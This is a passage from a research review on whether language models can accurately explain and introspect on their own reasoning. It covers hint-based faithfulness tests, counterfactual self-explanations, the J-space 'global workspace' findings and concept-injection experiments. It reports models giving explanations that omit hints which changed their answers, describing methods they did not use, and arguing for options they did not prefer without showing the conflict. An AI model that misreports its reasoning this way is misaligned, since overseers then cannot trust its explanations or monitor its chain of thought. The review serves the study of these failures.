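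One way to exclude Blockhead is to consider how much a system has to store. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of a system as

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description. A system knows a subject if N can grow without limit while C stays the same. Even for conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, Blockhead would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, which gives it a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A multiplication program, however, can handle numbers of any length without getting longer, so by this definition it knows multiplication.

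Many people will still find this too generous. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a similar worry by treating representation as a matter of degree. A Roomba robot vacuum may partly meet some of their five conditions, but language models meet them much more fully. This answer is sensible, but it makes "the model reasons" less informative, because the claim's meaning then depends on which conditions the model meets and how fully. A model could meet them for Othello boards or kidney disease without meeting them for its own reasoning.

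### Reasoning well without knowing how

The multiplication program has no representation of its own method, so it could never report that method. Similarly, fluent speakers notice at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but often can't say which rule it breaks. Reasoning well therefore doesn't imply knowing how one reasoned. Functionalists can accept this, because finding an answer and keeping track of how one found it are different functional roles.

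Goldstein and Levinstein wrote their conditions for representations of the world, but they can also apply to a model's representation of itself. Claude would know that it had estimated the total of 36 and 59 only if it had an internal state that carried this information and shaped its explanation. Models can put some of their internal representations into words, but nobody has shown that Claude had such a state when it explained the sum.

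Interpretationism makes it easier to credit Claude with a belief about its method, but not with knowledge. If Claude keeps saying that it carried the 1 and answers follow-up questions accordingly, an interpretationist may conclude that it believes this, even though it did not carry the 1.

The condition about selection may be the hardest to meet. In Claude's case, training favoured internal states that helped it match people's explanations of addition, whether or not those states tracked its own method. Developers could change this by rewarding a model for describing its own processing accurately, but they would need a way to check the descriptions.

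## Whether the stated reasons match what produced the answer

Researchers can test a self-explanation by changing the question to see whether the answer changes, or by examining and altering the model's activations. Sceptics argue that models only imitate explanations. If so, their explanations should match what a person would find plausible, even when the real causes of their answers change.

### Planted hints

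The best-known tests add a cue to the question. *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) gives the example of asking a model whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6, then asking again with a remark that the suggested answer is 3. If the model switches from 6 to 3, the remark changed its answer, and researchers check whether the explanation mentions the remark.

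*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used tests of this kind and found that a chain of thought can leave out a cue that changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that models trained to reason in writing before they reply also used hints and often didn't mention them.

When a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, the rest of its explanation may still be true. Suppose researchers add a remark to the notes on a 70-year-old with pneumonia, saying that a colleague would admit her. The model recommends admission and cites her age. When the researchers delete the remark, the model recommends sending her home, so the remark mattered. But if they keep the remark and lower her age to 35, the model might also send her home. In that case the recommendation depended on both the remark and her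 age, and the explanation is incomplete but not false. A hint test can't show whether the stated reason also mattered, because researchers vary only the hint. The omission is still serious for anyone checking whether improper influences affect the model.

Hint tests also become less informative as hints change fewer of a model's answers, because only the changed answers count towards the result. If 400 answers change and the model mentions the hint in half of its explanations for them, the standard error of that proportion is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. If only 10 change, it is about 16 points. Those 10 are also likely to be unusual, for example because the model was already unsure of the answer. And a model whose answers are rarely changed by planted hints may still fail to mention other influences. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, targeted tests detect only the failures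 that researchers thought to look for.

Researchers can vary what is already in the question instead of planting something new. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention, and reports patterns of unfaithfulness in three models on two sets of questions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) has models choose their three most important factors from a fixed list. It measures a factor's necessity by removing it to see whether the output changes, and its sufficiency by keeping it and removing the other changeable information. The models' rankings agreed only partly with these scores, and the three factors they named were not reliably the three strongest by either measure.

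The two measures can give different results for a good explanation. If a patient's age and her low oxygen level would each be enough to get her admitted, removing her age doesn't change the decision. The explanation "I relied on her age" then passes the test of sufficiency but fails the test of necessity.

Noise complicates all these tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers to the same input, and that deleting a comma can change its answer. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the edited concept mattered. Researchers need to ask each question repeatedly and compare the effect of a meaningful edit with that of a trivial one, but they rarely measure the effect of noise separately.

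### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model can also explain an answer by saying what would have changed it. For example, a model that rates a patient at high risk of heart disease might say it would have predicted low risk if her blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. Researchers can test this claim by giving the model a counterfactual input, which is the original question with only the blood pressure changed.

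*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three simple tasks. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four details, such as age and education, so the researchers could ask for a prediction on every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and see exactly where each model's answers changed.

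They next asked each model to alter a case so that it would have given the other answer, and put the altered case to the same model in a fresh conversation. They called the alteration valid if the answer changed. To measure whether it was larger than necessary, they calculated

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

where z is the original case, z′ is the model's altered version, and z* is the nearest case that would really have changed the answer. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the data.

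With no further instructions, the models' edits nearly always changed their answers but were far larger than needed. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time but overshot by 16 percent of the span on income, 42 percent on house prices and 50 percent on heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46 percent of cases it chose the largest house available, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms, which anyone could guess would work without knowing anything about o3.

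When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid changes fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest valid change only 15 percent of the time, and no model did so more than 32 percent of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues considered whether the task was too difficult or unstable. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 91 percent of its failed alterations failed under every wording. The distance calculation wasn't the problem in the best models either, since o3 always picked the closest of four options. The models more likely failed because they didn't try to predict their own answers. On the house-price task, 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 often discussed the decision boundary of some external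 model and never addressed whether the change would alter DeepSeek-R1's own answer. Explicitly instructing the model to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

These failures are evidence against a precise kind of self-knowledge. A model could be right that blood pressure influenced its prediction but wrong about the exact reading at which the prediction would change. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers simplified the tasks to find the smallest change that would alter a prediction.

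Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more encouraging results for larger models. They asked ten open models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The share of edits that changed the classification rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence for the original classification.

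This trend may reflect skill at the task more than self-knowledge. If a model replaces "terrible" with "great" in a review, almost any competent reader will classify the review differently, including the model itself. Larger models are better at both writing such edits and classifying the result, so their success rate would rise even if they had no special knowledge of themselves.

Prompts also affected how good the explanations looked. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked, but changed the models' answers less often. In 12 of 20 settings, the models did best when they classified and edited the text in the same conversation. Stored activations from the classification may have helped, but so may the earlier question and answer, which were still in the conversation.

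Checking can make these explanations much more reliable. Randl and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had models produce many candidate alterations and kept only those that changed the answer. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.4 probability of success, the chance of at least one success in six attempts is about 95 percent. The method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard way of estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It gives good evidence of what an answer depends on, but that evidence comes from checking the model's suggestions, and the check would work equally well on suggestions from another model.

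### Checking explanations against activations

An edit to the input can also lead a model to base its new answer on some other part of the text. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, therefore looked for the concepts a model named inside the model itself. They extracted the concepts from an explanation, tested each one against the activations behind the answer, and calculated the share that passed:

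faithfulness = named concepts that pass / all named concepts

One set of questions required two steps. For example, to name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If its explanation mentioned Bergman, the researchers used a tool called Patchscopes to translate the relevant activations into words and check whether his name appeared. For classification tasks, they removed a named concept from the activations and measured whether the model's confidence in its answer changed. The table gives the average score, in percent, for explanations of correct answers.

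| Model | Two-step questions | News articles | Legal documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4 | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1 | 86.6 | 94.8 |

Larger Gemma models did better on the two-step questions, but size had no consistent effect on classification. Even when the models answered a two-step question correctly, the tool found the right intermediate step in their activations only 48 to 65 percent of the time. The models may have learned a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. If a model took this shortcut and then mentioned Bergman, it would be giving a good reason for its answer, but not the reason it produced that answer.

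The tool could also have missed a step, and finding Bergman's name doesn't prove that the model used it. The classification test provides better causal evidence. But both versions score only what a model mentions, so a model that named one real influence and omitted a planted hint would get full marks.

Some of the unfaithful explanations may have been avoidable. Bhan and colleagues identified a pattern of activations associated with faithful explanations and added it while a model was explaining itself. This made about 9 to 11 percent of the unfaithful explanations of two-step answers faithful. In one case, the model first named the linguist Morris Halle, but with the pattern added it named Noam Chomsky, whom the tool had found in its activations. That information was apparently already in the activations when the model named Halle.

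Nguyen and colleagues ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. Their measure, SCSuff, doesn't need the model's activations. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. It then sees only the explanation and writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation. Finally, it answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original. For example, if a model recommended admitting a patient because she was 82, it would write notes for other 82-year-olds. If it then recommended sending some of them home, age alone couldn't account for the original recommendation.

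Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the answer is the same for every input that fits the explanation. The patient's age might be sufficient in a hospital ward where every 82-year-old is seriously ill, but not in the general population. The researchers had the model generate the inputs so that they would match its own assumptions, which should work in its favour. But its explanations were still generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

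An insufficient explanation is not necessarily false, since people also leave out much that they expect others to know. An explanation can also be sufficient but unfaithful, as when Claude said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That description is enough to work out the answer, and another sum that fits it, such as 39 + 56, also comes to 95. Claude would probably do well on SCSuff even though it didn't use the method it described.

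### What a model is ready to put into words

These tests measure how often explanations match the process but don't explain why some do and others don't. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic offer a possible reason in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, using a method called the Jacobian lens:

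1. They took the activations h at one layer ℓ and position t, and calculated how a tiny change in them would affect the final layer at that position t′ = t and at every later position t′. The resulting table of effects is called a Jacobian.
2. They averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts: Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).
3. To read a new set of activations, they multiplied it by Jℓ and converted the result into scores for words, just as the model does with its final layer.

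The lens gives a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. An activation might promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text, so the lens averages across texts to find its general tendency to promote the word. About 25 of these word patterns are typically active at once, and together they form the part of the activations that the researchers call the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

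The researchers had already shown that changing this part changes which sport a model says it is thinking of. Changing it also affects reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements led to the expected new answer on 70 percent of two-step questions.

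A model can use a single pattern in many kinds of reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly when the lens had shown little sign of the original word.

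Gurnee and colleagues tested what models can do without the J-space by removing the ten strongest word patterns at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of a smaller model with its J-space intact. But the suppressed model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before.

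Much of what a model does therefore seems to happen outside the J-space, even when the same information is inside it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passages were in French, but when asked to continue them, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers found something similar with line lengths. A model that continues a passage with regular line breaks has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. Changing that count in the J-space from the forties to the sixties didn't move the line breaks, but it shifted the model's answer from 46 to 65 when the researchers asked for the length of a line.

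In these experiments, the model could normally report the line length correctly, but it did so using a representation that played no part in where it broke the line. A correct report about the relevant information therefore does not show that the report came from the process that produced the behaviour.

### Which explanations to expect to be accurate

Gurnee and colleagues didn't ask the model to justify its answers, so any conclusion about explanations is a prediction. Explanations should be most accurate when a model reaches its answer through separate steps that it can name. For example, if a model works out that the animal that spins webs has 8 legs by first representing "spider", that representation helps produce the answer, and the model can also mention it. Explanations should be less accurate for quick classifications, grammar and other processing that doesn't need the J-space.

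Arithmetic may involve both kinds of processing. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. If it said it had added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7, it would probably be right. If it then explained how it had added 4 and 17, it might well describe the schoolbook method, as Claude did with 36 and 59.

Many tests of self-explanations use classification tasks, such as judging film reviews. If the prediction is right, these are among the hardest cases, and poor results on them may not apply to multi-step reasoning. The NeuroFaith results give this little support, since some models scored higher on news articles than on two-step questions. But the comparison is weak because Bhan and colleagues used different measures for the two tasks and much smaller models.

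A model may also leave out something it is ready to say. In another experiment, the researchers found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the beginning of its reply so that it chose the other option. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for the option it hadn't preferred, with no sign of the conflict in its argument. In a later experiment, they trained a model to state relevant ethical principles when someone interrupted it to ask, and this training also changed its behaviour when nobody interrupted it.

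The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss a reason that takes several words to state. It also lists concepts without any structure. If it returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", researchers can't tell whether the model represents one as a reason for another, which a defender of the taking condition would want to know. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results are mostly unreadable, either because the J-space is empty there or because the lens doesn't work. Because of these limits, some processing that appears to lie outside the J-space may be verbalizable in a way the method can't detect.

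### Reservations from neuroscience

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a "global workspace". In this theory of consciousness, the brain has many specialised processes that work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to all of them. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), call the discovery a landmark but have several reservations:

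- In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once, which they call ignition. The first draft of the Anthropic research had not shown this. Later experiments found that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word in its middle layers, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated.
- Twenty-five active concepts seemed too many, since human working memory holds three or four items. Further tests suggested that many of the words belong together and that the J-space holds about six unrelated ideas in total.
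- Brain activity can sustain itself through loops, while a model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Writing text and reading it back may partly make up for this.
- A model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so its sense of self, if it has one, is probably very different from a person's.

The last two points matter more for whether a model is conscious than for whether its explanations are accurate. A model doesn't need a body to report that it thought of a spider. Dehaene and Naccache's view of human introspection is more relevant here. They think people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow computations carried out one step at a time, and that people invent an interpretation for much of the rest. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar limit and cite Claude's explanation of addition as an example, but they acknowledge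 that the evidence is still thin. They also want to know whether the J-space represents a model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

### When the answer depends on the chain of thought

A chain of thought may be more accurate than an explanation written afterward because the model can use it to reach the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues (2025) object to the many studies that treat chains of thought as a way to interpret models. Those studies assume that the text is connected to the process behind the answer, but researchers have to establish that connection for each kind of case.

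One way to test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) describes two versions of this test. Lanham and colleagues had another model insert mistakes into the written steps, while Paul and colleagues replaced the steps with ones written for a different question. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on the altered step. But it may also have disregarded the step because it contradicted the question, so researchers need to check whether the correct information is still available elsewhere.

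The J-space experiments suggest that an answer is more likely to depend on the chain of thought when the problem is too long or difficult for the model to solve without writing. Suppressing the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replaced work that the model would otherwise have done internally. On an easy question, the model may already have the answer and write the steps only because users expect them.

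Even when a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the chain may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer. A hint can influence which steps the model writes without appearing in any of them. The maze experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues also showed that a model can benefit from steps that make no sense as reasoning. To trust a particular step, researchers need to show that changing it changes the answer in the way the new content implies. In the museum example, changing Monday to Tuesday should lead the model to conclude that the museum is open.

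Reports in September 2026 described models that do more of their reasoning outside text, so less of it would appear in a chain of thought.

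## Whether a model knows anything about itself that an observer could not infer

Even an accurate self-explanation may be one that anyone could have given. Nisbett and Wilson's observers never saw the job applicant's file, yet they estimated the effect of each detail about as well as the people who had read it. Researchers therefore test for self-knowledge by looking for facts about a model that it can report more accurately than an outsider could infer them. They first tested reports about the model's behaviour, and more recently have altered its activations to see whether it detects the change.

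### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations. They also trained a different model, the observer, to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour, and it was less accurate. If the first model's predictions had relied only on information about its behaviour, the observer should have done just as well. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, count this result among the growing evidence that models can introspect.

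But the observer was at a disadvantage because it was a different model. Similar models tend to answer alike, so each can predict the other fairly well from what it would say itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald studied linguistic judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and found that models predict one another better the more alike they are. A model is most similar to itself, but its predictions of itself were no better than that similarity would explain. Lederman and Mahowald note that the models in that experiment were fairly small.

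Lindsey discusses both results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that the model in Binder's experiment may simply have run through the hypothetical case and reported the result. In the same way, a woman can find out whether a joke would make her laugh by imagining hearing it, which nobody else can do for her, without knowing why it is funny.

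Laine and colleagues came closer to asking about reasons. According to Lindsey, they gave models scenarios where two decision rules applied equally well and asked which rule the model would use. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs, but every model was only marginally better than chance at predicting which rule it would use. These are old models, but the result shows that the two abilities can differ widely.

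### Describing habits learned in training

Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a particular way, such as making risky decisions, and found that the models could describe this behavior when asked. An observer could easily tell whether a model took risks by watching it make a few decisions, but could not tell from the question alone.

The risky decisions and the description that looks like self-knowledge may both come from the model's picture of the assistant, as Shiller suggested. Lederman and Mahowald mention work by Bozoukov and colleagues that traced this kind of self-description to a single activation pattern specific to the habit. That fits Shiller's explanation, but it would also fit a model that had learned something true about itself. In either case, the model can describe a general tendency, but its explanation of a particular decision may still be wrong.

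### Guessing the sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's example of lightweight introspection was a model judging its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Song and colleagues tested this on four models from OpenAI and Google. They asked each model to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether its temperature was high or low. They varied the real temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

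The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about an imaginary animal. The models seem to have based their answers on how creative the sentence was, which depended mostly on the instructions.

Song and colleagues then had every model judge the other models' sentences, using only sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. The models were no more accurate on their own sentences than on other models', and no better than guessing on either.

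This is good evidence against one claim to self-knowledge, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The sampling software applies it only after the model has computed its scores for each token, so the temperature is never part of the activations. It affects only which words are chosen, and an observer can read those too. A model could fail this test and still have access to states that are in its activations.

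### Predicting labels taken from activations

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that nobody should be able to work out the report from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this to reflection in some programming languages. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them.

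They applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who used short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", some of which described moral wrongs. For each statement, Ji-An and colleagues computed w · h, which measures how far the model's activations h point in a chosen direction w, and they sorted the statements into two groups by this number. They then showed the model some statements with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model's accuracy was well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

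Singh and colleagues found that the model may not have needed its activations to work out the labels. When they chose the direction by a standard statistical method, a simple classifier given only the words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model. In another version, the direction separated moral from immoral statements, so the model could have worked out the labels by judging whether each statement was moral. When the researchers shuffled the moral labels before calculating the direction, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

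The shuffled version is a harsh test, since a direction based on random labels may not correspond to anything the model uses. People can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either. But the classifier's success is harder to dismiss, and Singh and colleagues got the same result with a second experiment, in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured the true or the false answer. For the false answer, Gemma 3 27B chose the right one of three levels 42 percent of the time. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign that anything was wrong, was right 50 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on something simple, such as how common the names are.

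### How concept injection works

The way around this problem is to change the activations and leave the text alone. Lindsey devised a test of this kind, concept injection, in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens it to neurosurgery. It works as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for the same request with other words leaves a pattern v for bread.
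2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and that he will do so on some trials but not others.
3. He then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. As the model reads the question and writes its answer, he adds the pattern to its activations h at that layer, so that h′ = h + α · v. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
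4. He repeats the question without injecting anything, to find out how often the model raises a false alarm.

The question is the same on every trial, so a person reading it couldn't tell whether the researcher had injected anything. But once the model had started to talk about the concept, its answer could reveal it. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, named the concept correctly and, before mentioning the concept, said that it had detected a thought.

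Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength. None of the nine commercial Claude models he tested raised a false alarm in 100 trials. If a model's true false-alarm rate were p, the chance of seeing none in n trials would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 100, this falls below 5 percent once p exceeds 3 percent, so the true rate is probably under 3 percent, and the successes can't all be lucky guesses.

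Still, Claude failed four times out of five under the best conditions Lindsey found. It often denied noticing anything. In one such denial, with "ocean" injected, it said the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Very strong injections made it talk about the concept without recognising it as foreign, or write nonsense. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns rarely had any effect, and even with strong ones it reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

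Explaining the set-up also mattered. When Lindsey only asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall. Among the other models, success was only weakly related to general ability, and models that had only learned to predict text raised false alarms at least as often as they succeeded.

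### Whether injection just makes models say yes

A model might say "yes" because the injection disturbs its answers in general. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used a more sensitive check on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They measured the gap g between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO". If these are the only two options,

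P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

With no injection, g was −3.96, which gives "yes" a probability of about 2 percent. A strong injection in the earliest layer raised g by 3.19, which would bring the probability to about 32 percent. But the same injection raised g by 3.22 for unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical at every layer and strength, so the model's answers about injected thoughts gave no evidence of introspection.

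Lindsey's check could have missed a shift like this because he counted answers instead of measuring scores. If Claude is very sure that people can't breathe underwater, a push towards "yes" won't change its answer, but an equal push might change a less confident "no" about injected thoughts. *Introspection or entropy?* first reproduces Lindsey's result in other open models, then compares the two kinds of question in them and argues that these models don't pass the test either. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure these scores in the Claude models Lindsey used.

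Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model couldn't get right just by being more inclined to say "yes". They showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked which one. At the best setting, the model was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The researchers moved the injection from sentence to sentence, so neither the wording nor the order could explain the results.

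Llama could do this only when the injection came in the first few layers. Hahami and colleagues think the later layers have too little time to combine the signals before the disturbance fades. Even so, a small model that failed the yes-or-no test completely could identify the disturbance's location and strength.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the injection layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4 to 54 percent of its usable answers and Llama in 4 to 32 percent. Neither raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so by the same calculation as before, their true false-alarm rates could be as high as 10 and 6 percent.

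The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept. Neither named it correctly more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75 percent of cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Other wrong guesses tended to be pleasant, concrete things such as dogs, and they weren't related to the injected concept. If the models had partly recognised the concept, at least some of their wrong guesses would probably have been related to it.

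Three further results suggest that noticing a thought and naming it are separate processes:

- The researchers put the concept word into the model's mouth earlier in the conversation, so that it replied "Bread." instead of "Ok." to the instructions. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection.
- When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, it noticed about as often, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
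- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Its correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When the models do name the concept, they do so because the continuing injection eventually steers their output toward it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal can come with a made-up story about its content.

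Some of Qwen's apparent noticing of injected thoughts may not be real either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where this didn't happen, but even at one of those, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the question about its own injected thoughts more often than to any of these, and that difference is the remaining evidence of introspection.

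### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the most striking effect of wording, in an experiment with a Qwen model. Giving the model a document about the cache raised its probability of answering "yes" from 0.3 to 39.9 percent after an injection, and barely increased false alarms.

The signal also appeared without the document. The researchers converted the activations at each of the 64 layers into the answer the model would have given at that point. After an injection, "yes" became more likely from about layer 48 and approached certainty around layer 60 in the strongest cases, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models, including on trials where the model said "no". Sampling a model's answers can therefore suggest that it detected nothing even when its middle layers carry a clear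 signal.

Qwen's activations also contained information about which concept it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a list of nine concepts and measured the mutual information between the concept X they had injected and the one Y that it picked:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The result is 0 bits if the choices are unrelated to the injections and log₂ 9 (about 3.17) bits if every choice is correct. With the best prompt, it was 1.66 bits near the end of the model. Qwen picked "programming" almost every time it was correct and "death" 89 percent of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread".

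This seems to contradict the finding that models don't know what they have noticed. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes it more likely to come up, so a model can pick the word "death" from a list without recognising that death was the injected concept. The researchers had stopped injecting before the model chose, but the traces left in the cache could have had the same effect.

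The other prompts make the 39.9 percent harder to interpret. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient worked better than an accurate description of the experiment, and it worked best with a page of meaningless filler text. Falsely telling Qwen that the researchers had retrained it gave results similar to telling it the truth. The document that had helped Qwen reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Injection also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Under several prompts, though not the one that produced the 39.9 percent, this change was larger than the change in Qwen's answer about injection.

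### Whether models can tell an injection from a strange prompt

Concept injection satisfies Singh and colleagues' first condition, because the text doesn't reveal the injection, but they doubt that it satisfies the second. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that its state was unusual would have got the same score.

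To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's result, with many correct detections and very few false alarms, but both also reported injected thoughts on the new trials. When asked whether a trial contained an injection, a manipulative prompt or neither, Llama did little better than chance and usually chose "injection", while Qwen usually chose "neither".

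These models were therefore reacting to anything unusual, whether it came from the prompt or from an injection. Singh and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 70B would count as much more introspective than Claude on Lindsey's test, which is a reason to doubt that the test measures introspection. They leave open whether the models can introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish unusual prompts from injections.

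The experiment doesn't rule out second-order computation either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A system could represent what it is thinking about without knowing how the thought got there, just as a woman with a song stuck in her head can know which song it is without knowing where she heard it. But Lindsey acknowledges that he didn't directly show that Claude represents its own states.

### Shiller's review of a year of results

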